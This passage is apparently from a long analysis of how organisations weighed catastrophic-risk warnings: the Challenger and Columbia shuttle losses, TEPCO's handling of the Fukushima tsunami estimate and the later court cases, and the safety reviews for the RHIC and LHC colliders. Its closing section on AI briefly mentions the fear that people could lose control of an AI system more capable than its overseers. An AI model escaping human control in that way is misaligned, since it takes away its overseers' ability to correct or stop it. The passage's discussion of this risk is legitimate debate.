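Feynman asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely a flight was to end in the loss of the shuttle. Working engineers said roughly 1 in 100, and managers said as little as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one. The launch range's safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets. Feynman thought careful work might bring the failure rate for one such rocket a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

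Engineers disagreed about the risk. For the main engines alone, those at the manufacturer estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while those at Marshall estimated it at 1 in 300.

The shuttle's 24 successful flights did little to settle whether the engineers or the managers were right about the risk. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row is 0.99²⁴, or about 79 per cent. At the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, it is 99.98 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should have been only 56 per cent confident in the managers' figure after 24 flights. The loss of *Challenger* was 1,000 times as likely on the engineers' estimate as on the managers'. By the time NASA retired the shuttle in 2011, it had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

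The damaged rings were better evidence of the risk than the number of successful flights. As Feynman argued, a system that rarely fails should also have few near failures, but the boosters had them regularly.

### Vaughan's explanation

The Rogers Commission blamed poor communication and customer pressure. It concluded that Marshall's managers tended to keep problems to themselves, and that Thiokol had reversed its position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". It thought the launch would probably not have gone ahead if the senior officials had known all the facts.

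Diane Vaughan's alternative account, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), begins with the years before the launch, when the engineers and managers working on the joint repeatedly found damage, studied it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each decision became the precedent for the next. The warnings looked weaker at the time than they do in hindsight, because damage on one flight could be followed by none on the next, and frequent damage came to seem routine. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Boisjoly and his colleagues were among those who had approved earlier flights.

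Production pressure came from outside the group. NASA had promised Congress a cheap shuttle that would fly often, and its staff came to regard schedules and budgets as ordinary parts of engineering. Vaughan does not think anyone knowingly traded lives for the schedule. NASA had postponed this launch the day before because of crosswinds.

Structural secrecy explains why senior officials knew so little. People at each level of review summarised the problem for the level above, and in one case they cut the 18-page briefing to one chart.

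In Vaughan's account, the participants followed the rules on the evening before the launch. NASA's engineering culture required numerical evidence, so Boisjoly's observations had little influence. Mulloy handled the O-ring concern at his own level of management because the launch rules set no minimum temperature for the joints. Vaughan concludes that the disaster resulted from conformity to rules, and that blaming a manager would not remove its causes.

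### The case for misconduct

Others see ordinary wrongdoing by managers. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Charles Perrow objected that Vaughan had substituted culture for power as the explanation. In his view, managers overruled the engineers because they had the authority and an interest in doing so. McDonald also holds individual managers responsible in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009).

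Some of the Rogers Commission's evidence supports them. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the level above, and it did not report this one, so the claim that everyone followed the rules is too strong. Thiokol also had a commercial motive. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor. After he and McDonald testified, the company reassigned both, although it denied this was a punishment and later put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint.

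Vaughan's theory explains the four years of accepted damage well, because a company worried about its contract had every reason to avoid losing a shuttle. It explains the half-hour discussion in Utah less well. Lund did not notice that the burden of proof had moved, which fits her account. But Mason's remark about hats suggests he knew he was setting engineering advice aside, though he may still have believed the launch was safe.

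### Columbia

NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters. No booster joint failed again. But on 16 January 2003, during the launch of the shuttle *Columbia*, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the shuttle's left wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing as *Columbia* returned through the atmosphere, and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven.

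The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found a history much like that of the O-rings. The shuttle's design did not allow for foam strikes, but they had happened on many flights without disaster, and NASA had come to treat them mainly as a maintenance problem. During the flight, engineers asked for photographs of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Managers did not pursue the requests because nobody had shown that the photographs were necessary. The engineers had to show that the wing was probably damaged before they could get the photographs they needed to check it.

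Vaughan worked for the board and contributed to its chapter comparing the two accidents, so its agreement with her is not fully independent. The engineers' unanswered requests are documented, though, whichever theory best explains them. The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the institutional failures behind the loss of *Challenger*.

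## Fukushima Daiichi: a tsunami estimate sent for further study

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had nearly three years to respond to a calculation that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on the north-east coast of Japan. It asked an engineering society to study the calculation method and kept the plant running. The study was unfinished when a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck offshore on 11 March 2011. The resulting tsunami flooded the plant, and three of its six reactors melted down. Japanese courts have since disagreed about whether TEPCO's executives had a duty to do more.

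### Ten metres above the sea

When TEPCO built the plant, it cut a bluff about 35 metres high down to 10 metres above sea level. Reactors 1 to 4 stood at that height, and the seawater cooling pumps stood at 4 metres. The original design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. TEPCO raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and to 6.1 metres in 2009.

The earthquake cut the plant off from the grid. The reactors shut down, but most of the systems for removing their decay heat now needed electricity from diesel generators or batteries. According to a 2025 Tokyo High Court judgment, the main electrical equipment at reactors 1 to 4 was on ground floors and in basements, and nobody had sealed the doors and air vents against water. The tsunami was about 13 metres high, and the court found that one reaching only a metre above the ground could have knocked out all the power.

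### Ishibashi's article

In October 1997 Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist at Kobe University, described this kind of accident in the Japanese science journal *Kagaku*. He argued that a great earthquake could both cut a plant's outside power and disable its backup generators, causing the core to melt while the earthquake also hampered rescue and evacuation. He called this combination *genpatsu-shinsai*, a nuclear earthquake disaster. His main example was the Hamaoka plant, on the coast south-west of Tokyo, where seismologists expected a great earthquake.

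The legislature of Shizuoka, Hamaoka's prefecture, considered the article. Haruki Madarame, a nuclear engineer at the University of Tokyo, told the legislature in writing that Ishibashi was a nobody in nuclear engineering. This reply tried to discredit the source, and it was a poor answer because how strongly the ground might shake was a question for seismologists. Madarame headed the government's Nuclear Safety Commission when the Fukushima accident happened.

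Ishibashi was right that one natural event could knock out every source of power. But he had worried mainly about a different plant and had emphasised shaking more than flooding. In 2011 he joined the commission that Japan's parliament set up to investigate the accident. The commission concluded that the earthquake might have damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived. Three other inquiries found no evidence of major earthquake damage, according to Eco-Business' *Fukushima disaster was man-made, investigation finds*.

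### The 2002 assessment and the Jogan tsunami

In July 2002 the government's earthquake research body gave a more specific warning in a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, which lies off the north-east coast. Historical records contained three earthquakes there in 400 years that had caused large tsunamis, in 1611, 1677 and 1896. None had been off Fukushima. The assessment treated the whole trench as one zone and concluded that such an earthquake could happen anywhere along it.

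Three earthquakes in 400 years is an average of 0.225 every 30 years, which gives about a 20 per cent chance (1 − e^(−0.225)) of at least one in 30 years. For any particular 200-kilometre stretch, such as the one off Fukushima, the assessment gave a chance of about 6 per cent.

Other officials doubted this. The Cabinet Office, which was responsible for disaster planning, preferred that the research body not publish, and got it to add a caution about the scarcity of data. In 2003 the research body rated its estimates of the location and probability of these earthquakes C for reliability, on a scale from A to D.

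The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), still asked TEPCO in August 2002 to calculate the tsunami that the assessment implied at the plant. A TEPCO engineer argued against doing so for about 40 minutes. He then consulted a seismologist who had disagreed with part of the assessment, and NISA let the company treat the matter as one possibility in its long-term research on tsunami probabilities. TEPCO had therefore deferred the question once before, six years ahead of its better-known decision.

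In 2004 an engineering committee asked six seismologists whether such earthquakes could happen anywhere along the trench or would recur only where they had happened before. On average, they gave 60 per cent weight to the first view and 40 per cent to the second.

Geologists were meanwhile studying the Jogan tsunami of 869, which had left sand far inland. TEPCO calculated that a repeat would reach a little under 10 metres at the plant. The High Court accepted that the usual check for uncertainty would probably have added 20 or 30 per cent, enough to put water on the site. At a NISA meeting in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's safety review had left out the Jogan earthquake. TEPCO gave the regulator its Jogan figures that September but did not change the plant.

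### The decision of July 2008

NISA had told operators in 2006 to check their plants against new earthquake guidelines. TEPCO's civil engineers concluded that they could not ignore the 2002 assessment in this review, partly because a seismologist who supported it would help judge the results. They had a subsidiary simulate an earthquake like that of 1896 off Fukushima. With the earthquake in the worst position, the simulated tsunami reached 15.7 metres at the southern edge of the site, but only 9.3 metres directly in front of reactors 1 to 4.

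On 10 June 2008 the engineers spent more than an hour and a half presenting this to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division. They said that keeping the water out might take a 10-metre wall on ground that was already 10 metres above sea level. Muto asked for more work on the probabilities, the permits for a breakwater and ways to protect equipment. On 31 July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers examine the source model first. TEPCO would use the older method in its review and build whatever the society's conclusions required. The engineers expected this to take about three years.

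When TEPCO explained this deferral to other companies, staff at Japan Atomic Power asked each other whether it was all right to put things off like this, but their company went along with it. In February 2009, at a meeting attended by TEPCO's chairman and president, Masao Yoshida mentioned that some people thought a tsunami of about 14 metres was possible, and nobody asked him what he meant. Yoshida headed the department responsible for nuclear equipment at the time, and by the time the tsunami struck he was running the plant.

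TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. By then, the company had put off acting on the figure and concealed it from the regulator for more than two and a half years. The concealment is harder to defend than the delay, because uncertainty about the figure was no reason to withhold it.

### TEPCO's reasons

The company's main defence is that it doubted the source model, and there is evidence that it did. When TEPCO consulted academics in October 2008, one called it rather excessive to use the assessment in the safety review, and none objected to waiting. But TEPCO's own engineers had written in July that they had no seismological data to refute the assessment, and in December another seismologist told the company that it would need positive evidence to disregard it. The engineers and the seismologist put the burden of proof on TEPCO, whereas Muto's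 decision in effect required the assessment to be proven before the company acted on it.

Cost also mattered. TEPCO expected a sea wall to take about four years and cost several tens of billions of yen. A 2007 earthquake had already shut its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, and pushed the company into a loss. The head of its earthquake centre told prosecutors that executives feared they would also have to close Fukushima Daiichi during the work. The High Court disbelieved another part of his statement, reasoning that he may have wanted to reduce his own responsibility.

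In an October 2012 reform plan, TEPCO admitted it had worried that new measures against severe accidents would alarm local people, encourage lawsuits and lead to demands for a shutdown. This admission describes the company's general attitude over many years and doesn't prove what Muto was thinking that July.

The amoral calculator model explains the delay better here than at Three Mile Island, because TEPCO knew a seawall would be expensive. But the High Court's findings are closer to Vaughan's account. The court found that even the engineers who wanted to adopt the assessment had no sense of urgency and were mainly trying to pass the review.

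### Tokai No. 2 and Onagawa

Japan Atomic Power, whose staff had questioned the delay, ran the Tokai No. 2 plant in Ibaraki, the prefecture south of Fukushima. In 2007 the prefecture published a tsunami estimate higher than the plant's own, and the company raised the wall around its seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. Partly with the 2002 assessment in mind, it also built an earth bank with soil left over from other work and fitted flood doors and shutters. The High Court considered the doors inadequate. In March 2011 the tsunami reached about 5.4 metres. Water got through a gap in the unfinished wall and disabled one of three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

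The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima, was closer to the earthquake and met a tsunami of about 13 metres. It stayed safe because it stood at 14.8 metres, although the earthquake lowered the ground by a metre and left a margin of less than a metre. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice president of the plant's owner, Tohoku Electric, had insisted on a high site in the 1960s and had cited the Jogan tsunami. Tohoku Electric was no readier than TEPCO to accept the 2002 assessment, though Onagawa is sometimes presented as proof of a better safety culture. In 2008 the company planned to consult academics to support its view that it did not need to design for the assessment's earthquakes, and it agreed with TEPCO's approach.

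### A "man-made" disaster

The parliamentary commission, known as NAIIC, reported in July 2012. Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) quotes its finding that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several opportunities to act. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described the relationship between NISA and TEPCO as regulatory capture, meaning that the company largely controlled the agency meant to supervise it.

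NISA's retreat in 2002 and its failure to press TEPCO over Jogan both support this finding. But the commission attributed the accident mainly to organisations and rules, and said that the competence of particular individuals was not the root cause. The courts then had to decide whether individuals were liable.

### The damages award and the acquittals

A group of shareholders sued TEPCO's former directors on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them, including Muto and the former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata, to pay the company 13.32 trillion yen, then about $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). The court asked whether the 2002 assessment was reliable enough to oblige directors to order tsunami defences. It found "considerable scientific reliability" in the work of the country's leading researchers and called Muto's delay extremely irrational, according to The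 Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). The court did not hold a fifth director liable because his failure to act began only in July 2010, when it was no longer clear that new defences would have prevented the accident.

The criminal case concerned 44 deaths, mostly of hospital patients and elderly people during the evacuation. Prosecutors had declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel overruled them and court-appointed lawyers took over. These lawyers argued that the executives should have shut the plant until it was protected. They did not claim that TEPCO could have finished a sea wall in time.

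Courts acquitted Katsumata, Muto and another former vice president, Ichiro Takekuro, in 2019 and 2023. Katsumata died in 2024, and the Supreme Court made the other two acquittals final on 5 March 2025. Masahide Maeda's *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (2025) quotes the decision, in which the test was whether the executives could have recognised a "realistic possibility" of a tsunami above 10 metres. The appeal court had reasoned that a shutdown is a serious step for a company with a legal duty to supply electricity, so it requires a correspondingly high degree of foreseeability. The Supreme Court saw nothing unreasonable in the appeal court's conclusion that the assessment fell short.

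One of the judges, Justice Kusano, agreed but suggested that a different charge, the executives' failure to report the 2008 calculation promptly to the state, might have been arguable. A duty to report would have required much weaker evidence of danger than a duty to shut the plant.

### The 2025 reversal

On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned the damages award. It agreed with the shareholders that the directors need only have foreseen a tsunami slightly above 10 metres, not one as large as the 2011 tsunami. But it reasoned that if such a tsunami was foreseeable enough to require defences, it could come at any time, so the directors would have had to shut the plant while the defences were built. The evidence therefore had to be strong enough to justify a shutdown to everyone affected, including people worried about electricity bills. The court thought the assessment was not that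 strong.

The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court. According to IMPO's *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*, their lawyer Hiroyuki Kawai called the judgment "logically flawed". He argued that nobody can predict earthquakes even now, so by the court's reasoning nobody could ever be liable. The High Court had partly anticipated this objection, and said that courts should in future accept less specific foreseeability in cases against nuclear directors.

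In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled by three to one that the state was not liable, because a wall designed for the 2008 calculation would probably not have stopped the 2011 tsunami. The calculation showed the highest water arriving from the south, but the real tsunami also came over the front of the site. Lower courts have followed this ruling. On 2 September 2026 the Osaka District Court rejected a claim against the state by 221 evacuees and ordered TEPCO to pay some of them about 90 million yen in total, as Zhang (2026) reports in *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者*. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports another ruling against the company, by the Sendai High Court on 16 October. Japanese law makes nuclear operators liable even without fault, so an order to compensate evacuees does not by itself mean that TEPCO should have heeded the warnings.

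### A wall or a shutdown

Much of the disagreement over the executives arises because people have different actions in mind. One was building a wall, which would have cost several tens of billions of yen. A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 0.2 per cent a year. If every such earthquake flooded the plant and caused 13.3 trillion yen of damage, the expected loss was about 27 billion yen a year, or 800 billion over 30 years, far more than the wall's cost. This rough estimate exaggerates the risk, because many such earthquakes would not have flooded the site, but the wall might still have been worth building if the true risk had been a tenth as large.

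A shutdown would have been far more expensive. The High Court assumed that TEPCO would also have had to close its second Fukushima plant, which the same calculation showed flooding. The two produced about 66 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and fuel for replacement power cost at least 6 yen more per kilowatt-hour, so closing them would have cost around 400 billion yen a year. On money alone, the assessment justified a wall but not a shutdown, even taken at face value. (The arithmetic leaves out deaths and the loss of whole communities, which would strengthen the case for both.)

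The risk estimate mattered as much as the choice of action. In 2004 TEPCO's subsidiary estimated the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at one of the reactors at slightly below 1 in 100,000 a year. At that rate the expected loss was only about 130 million yen a year, so even the wall would have been hard to justify. In its next analysis, which reached TEPCO after the accident, the subsidiary estimated that such a tsunami was almost ten times as likely.

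The High Court's reasoning is weak because it left no option between shutting the plant down and doing nothing. The court held that if the danger had been foreseeable, running the plant while defences were built would have been intolerable. Since the evidence did not justify a shutdown, it concluded that the directors had no duty to order any defences. Regulators usually accept some risk while an operator makes repairs, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX.

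A different weakness in the District Court's reasoning is that a sea wall started in August 2008 would probably not have been ready by March 2011. The shareholders argued that TEPCO could have made the buildings watertight in about two years. The High Court replied that engineers before the accident relied on keeping water off a site and would not have trusted doors alone against five metres of water. That was probably true of the industry, although Tokai No. 2 already had some watertight doors. Spare batteries and a generator on higher ground would have been cheap relative to even the lower estimates of the risk, although the right precaution is easier to identify now that we know where the water went.

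Directors who rely on experts still have a strong defence. In March 2026, a court in Toyama rejected shareholders' claims over another company's plan to restart its Shika plant. Japan Today's *Court rejects shareholders' bid to halt planned restart of Shika reactors* quotes the presiding judge as saying that a breach of duty "would not normally arise" if the operator decided to restart after experts had examined safety.

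## Particle colliders: a feared catastrophe answered with published analysis

Almost all physicists think the hazard feared at particle colliders, unlike those in the earlier cases, is not real. A collider accelerates two beams of particles to nearly the speed of light and smashes them together. Critics warned that two colliders might destroy the Earth. One was the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which started in 2000 at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. The other was the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, first switched on in 2008. Both laboratories published their reasons for thinking the machines safe. Outsiders who checked the reasoning found mistakes, though none that made a catastrophe likely.

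### Black holes, strangelets and vacuum decay

In 1999 Walter Wagner asked in a letter to Scientific American whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. The legal scholar Eric Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that Wilczek added, apparently as an afterthought, that RHIC might instead produce strangelets. Wilczek thought a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press took up the idea, and his reply started a new fear.

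Ordinary matter consists of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet is a hypothetical lump that also contains many of the heavier strange quarks. If strangelets were more stable than ordinary nuclei and had a negative charge, one could attract a nucleus, convert it, grow, and repeat the process until it had consumed the planet.

The second fear was of a microscopic black hole that would absorb matter faster than it lost energy. The third was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state, and a violent enough collision might create a bubble of a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

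Brookhaven's director asked Wilczek and three other physicists to review all three scenarios. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found no reason to delay the machine. Even on assumptions that exaggerated the effect, gravity in a RHIC collision would be too weak to form a black hole by a factor of about 10²². A strangelet could be dangerous only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough, their stable form was negatively charged, and a collision could make one. The reviewers thought each of these conditions unlikely. Collisions as hot as RHIC's would also be a poor way to make strangelets, and the lower-energy machines already running would have been more likely to produce them.

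### The cosmic-ray argument

Because these arguments relied on theory, the reviewers also looked for natural collisions of the same kind. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any collider can provide. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives the calculation for the LHC.

1. A cosmic ray striking a proton at rest needs an energy of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match a head-on LHC collision. Physicists have observed cosmic rays a thousand times more energetic than that.
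2. About 250,000 cosmic rays above this energy hit the Earth every second, which makes more than 3 × 10²² since the planet formed.
3. The LHC's two main detectors were each expected to see about 10¹⁷ collisions in their working lives. Nature has therefore carried out the LHC's whole programme on the Earth about 100,000 times. For the Sun, which is much larger, the figure is about a billion.
4. The Earth and the Sun are still here.

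For vacuum decay, the argument can include collisions anywhere in the visible universe, because a bubble formed anywhere would keep spreading. Jaffe and colleagues updated a 1983 calculation by Piet Hut and Martin Rees and estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions of iron nuclei at RHIC's energy had already occurred. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so they put the risk below 2 in 10³⁶. Counting only the rarer natural collisions of nuclei as heavy as gold, which RHIC would use, they put it below 2 in 10²⁶.

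One argument that strangelets posed no danger used the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have hit iron on its surface some 10²⁸ times without turning the Moon into strange matter. But those collisions were mostly less energetic than RHIC's, and a strangelet made in one would be moving fast and might break up before doing any harm. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some strangelets would be slow enough to survive and end up in new stars. A star that turned into strange matter would look like a supernova, so they used the rarity of supernovae to calculate that the risk over RHIC's planned ten years was below 1 in 50 million. This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet might decay before reaching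 a star but last long enough to be dangerous in a laboratory.

### Why dense stars were needed

The same problem of speed affects black holes. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, any black hole it creates keeps moving forward at great speed. In a collider, the beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel, so a new black hole may be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival is therefore evidence of collider safety only if the Earth would also have stopped the fast-moving black holes created by cosmic rays.

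Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, worked out which bodies would stop a black hole made by cosmic rays. Electrical forces would stop a charged one inside the Earth or, if it was heavier, inside the Sun, but a neutral one would pass through both. They therefore considered white dwarfs, which pack roughly the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth, and neutron stars, which are denser still. These would stop even a neutral black hole, which would then consume the star from within.

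The LHC could make black holes only if space had extra dimensions that made gravity much stronger over short distances. Giddings and Mangano considered how far this stronger gravity might reach. If it reached less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before the black hole consumed the planet. If it reached more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can see and know to be at least a billion years old. These ranges overlap, so the Earth would not be in danger whatever the reach. Where Giddings and Mangano were uncertain, they assumed the fastest growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star.

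Giddings and Mangano's argument was the third reason in nine years for not worrying about black holes. In 1999 Jaffe and colleagues had called strong gravitational effects at any foreseeable accelerator "a pipe dream". Within two years theorists were suggesting that the LHC might produce black holes, perhaps as often as once a second, as Cowen reported in Science News. CERN's next review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), relied on Stephen Hawking's prediction that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. Physicists broadly accept this prediction, but nobody has observed the effect directly, and a few papers questioned it. Giddings and Mangano's argument works even if Hawking was wrong.

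*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) treats these changes as a reason for caution and calls the assurances of 1999 "substantially mistaken". That is a little harsh, since the theories that undermined them are speculative and no experiment has found extra dimensions. The later arguments also assumed less than the earlier ones. But the reviewers of 1999 were more confident about future physics than they should have been.

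### How small a risk is small enough

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent did not think the colliders were especially dangerous, but in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) he objected to the claim that the cosmic-ray limits were reassuring by themselves. With six billion people alive, a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everyone amounts to 120 expected deaths. No government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Jaffe and colleagues' weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed 60,000 expected deaths.

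Their first version described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophe as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it. They also tightened the calculation and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. In April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the first version. Dar and his colleagues had written that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at the limit they had calculated, one catastrophe would be expected in that time.

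Kent proposed deriving a limit from existing safety policy. Under British rules for nuclear waste, the highest tolerable risk of killing a handful of people was about one in a million a year. Scaling this to the world's population gives a limit of roughly 1 in 10¹⁵ a year, or far lower if future generations count. Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the risk from colliders with the risk from asteroids, which might have around a one-in-a-billion chance of wiping out humanity each year. Kent replied that an industry killing 10,000 people a year could not excuse itself by pointing out how many die naturally.

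Richard Posner, an American federal judge, made a similar argument in economic terms in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). He valued the loss of the human race at $600 trillion, a figure he considered conservative. At that value, even a 1 in 10 million annual risk has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which a cost-benefit analysis of RHIC would have to include.

These calculations use upper limits, not estimates. As Kent stressed, the true risk could be zero, and it is zero if current theory is right. His criticism therefore does not weaken the theoretical case for safety. It shows that the cosmic-ray limits for strangelets could not replace that case, although the public had heard that they could.

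### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument may also contain an error. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report puts the risk at one in a billion, that the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that if it is flawed the chance of catastrophe is also 1 in 1,000. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Reassurance by number,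 which the regulators of American reactors also tried, therefore stops working when the number is much smaller than the chance of a mistake.

Ord and colleagues cite evidence that serious errors are common. One statistical model suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Physicists can also make serious errors when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had ignored how one lithium isotope would react.

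In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the collider reviews. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because we could not have observed our own planet's destruction. This is an extreme case of selection on the outcome. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for it by using the Earth's age. If such disasters were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that had formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. They still put the risk below one in a trillion a year. The problem affects the white-dwarf argument less, because distant stars could have vanished without killing anyone here.

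The most important number in the formula is P(X|not A), and nobody knows how to estimate it. It could be very low, because a mistake in a safety paper does not make a collider dangerous. If it were one in a billion in the example above, the total would stay at about one in a billion. Ord and colleagues calculate that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and CERN's argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then P(X|not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They call assuming so low a figure without an argument overly bold. Many physicists would find 0.15 per cent far too high, since the feared black hole would require several well-supported theories to fail in specific ways.

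Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case in layers. Any black holes a collider produced should decay; if they don't, they should stay charged and stop inside the Earth or Sun; and if they are stable and neutral, evidence from dense stars rules out any danger. If three independent arguments each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. But the probabilities can't be multiplied this way if the arguments could fail for a shared reason, and the first two rest on closely related physics.

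### Reviewers and courts

All the official reviewers were physicists, and many worked for the laboratories. One of Brookhaven's four reviewers, Wit Busza, led an experiment at RHIC. Five of the six physicists who wrote CERN's 2003 report came from outside CERN, but four of the five who wrote the 2008 report were on its staff. One of those four was Mangano, whose paper supplied the main new argument. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent, whose later paper CERN helped to fund, suggested a second team to play devil's advocate. Ord and colleagues also wanted experts from outside physics.

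CERN did arrange further checks. Five members of its Scientific Policy Committee, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, examined the 2008 report, and the full committee of 20 outside scientists endorsed it. Their summary, *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*, acknowledges that the white-dwarf argument would need more work to cover colliders of much higher energy. A physics journal published Giddings and Mangano's paper after anonymous review. Its reviewers also worked in the field, but few others could have followed the calculations. Publication mattered more than the choice of reviewers, because it allowed Kent, Tegmark and Bostrom to find mistakes that the official panels had missed.

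CERN answered its critics' arguments but also questioned their qualifications. Its public web page, *The safety of the LHC*, quotes a Nobel laureate who called the black-hole fears "rubbish" spread by "unqualified people seeking sensation or publicity". It also mentions that one critic, Otto Rössler, had a medical degree. Sir John Hill had also used the word "rubbish" about Kyshtym, but CERN's page links to detailed replies to Rössler's physics.

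Opponents also went to court. Physics World reported in 2008 that Wagner and Luis Sancho had sued in Hawaii to stop the LHC. The judge dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, because the United States had paid for less than a tenth of the machine and the environmental law they relied on covers only major federal actions. An appeal court added in 2010 that the American government did not control CERN and that a speculative fear was not an injury. Neither court examined the physics. Also in 2010, Germany's Constitutional Court rejected a complaint because the complainant had not coherently explained how the damage could occur. The judges said she had to do so even though the damage she feared was the destruction of the Earth. They put the burden of proof on the objector, as NASA's managers had before *Challenger*'s launch, but CERN had already published its own case for safety.

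### What safe operation shows

RHIC ran for about 25 years, and the LHC has been colliding protons since 2009. No one has detected a strangelet or a black hole at either collider. This record rules out a high risk but is weak evidence against a very small one. If the LHC had a one-in-a-million chance each year of destroying the Earth, the chance of 15 safe years would still be 99.9985 per cent. Nobody would have survived to record the Earth's destruction, and some of the imagined disasters would take millions of years to become noticeable.

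The measurements are better evidence of safety than the fact that the colliders have run without disaster. Ellis and colleagues had argued that strangelets would melt in heavy-ion collisions, which reach more than a trillion degrees, and compared making one to producing an ice cube in a furnace. Particle counts at RHIC closely matched this account. Ellis and colleagues said in advance that about a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test, and by 2011 CERN was reporting that the early data had confirmed the main assumptions.

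## Public warnings about AI and the answers of developers and governments

CERN could answer its critics with a calculation because cosmic rays had been causing collisions like those in its collider for billions of years. AI companies publish test results and risk reports, but they have no comparable natural record for an AI system more capable than the people in charge of it. Critics most fear that people will lose control of such a system. Some of these critics run the companies that build the technology, which was not true in any of the earlier cases.

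### From Mars to the extinction statement

In March 2015 Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the danger was remote and that nobody yet knew enough to do useful work on it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replied in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that a better comparison was a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

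In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asked all AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed the letter. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

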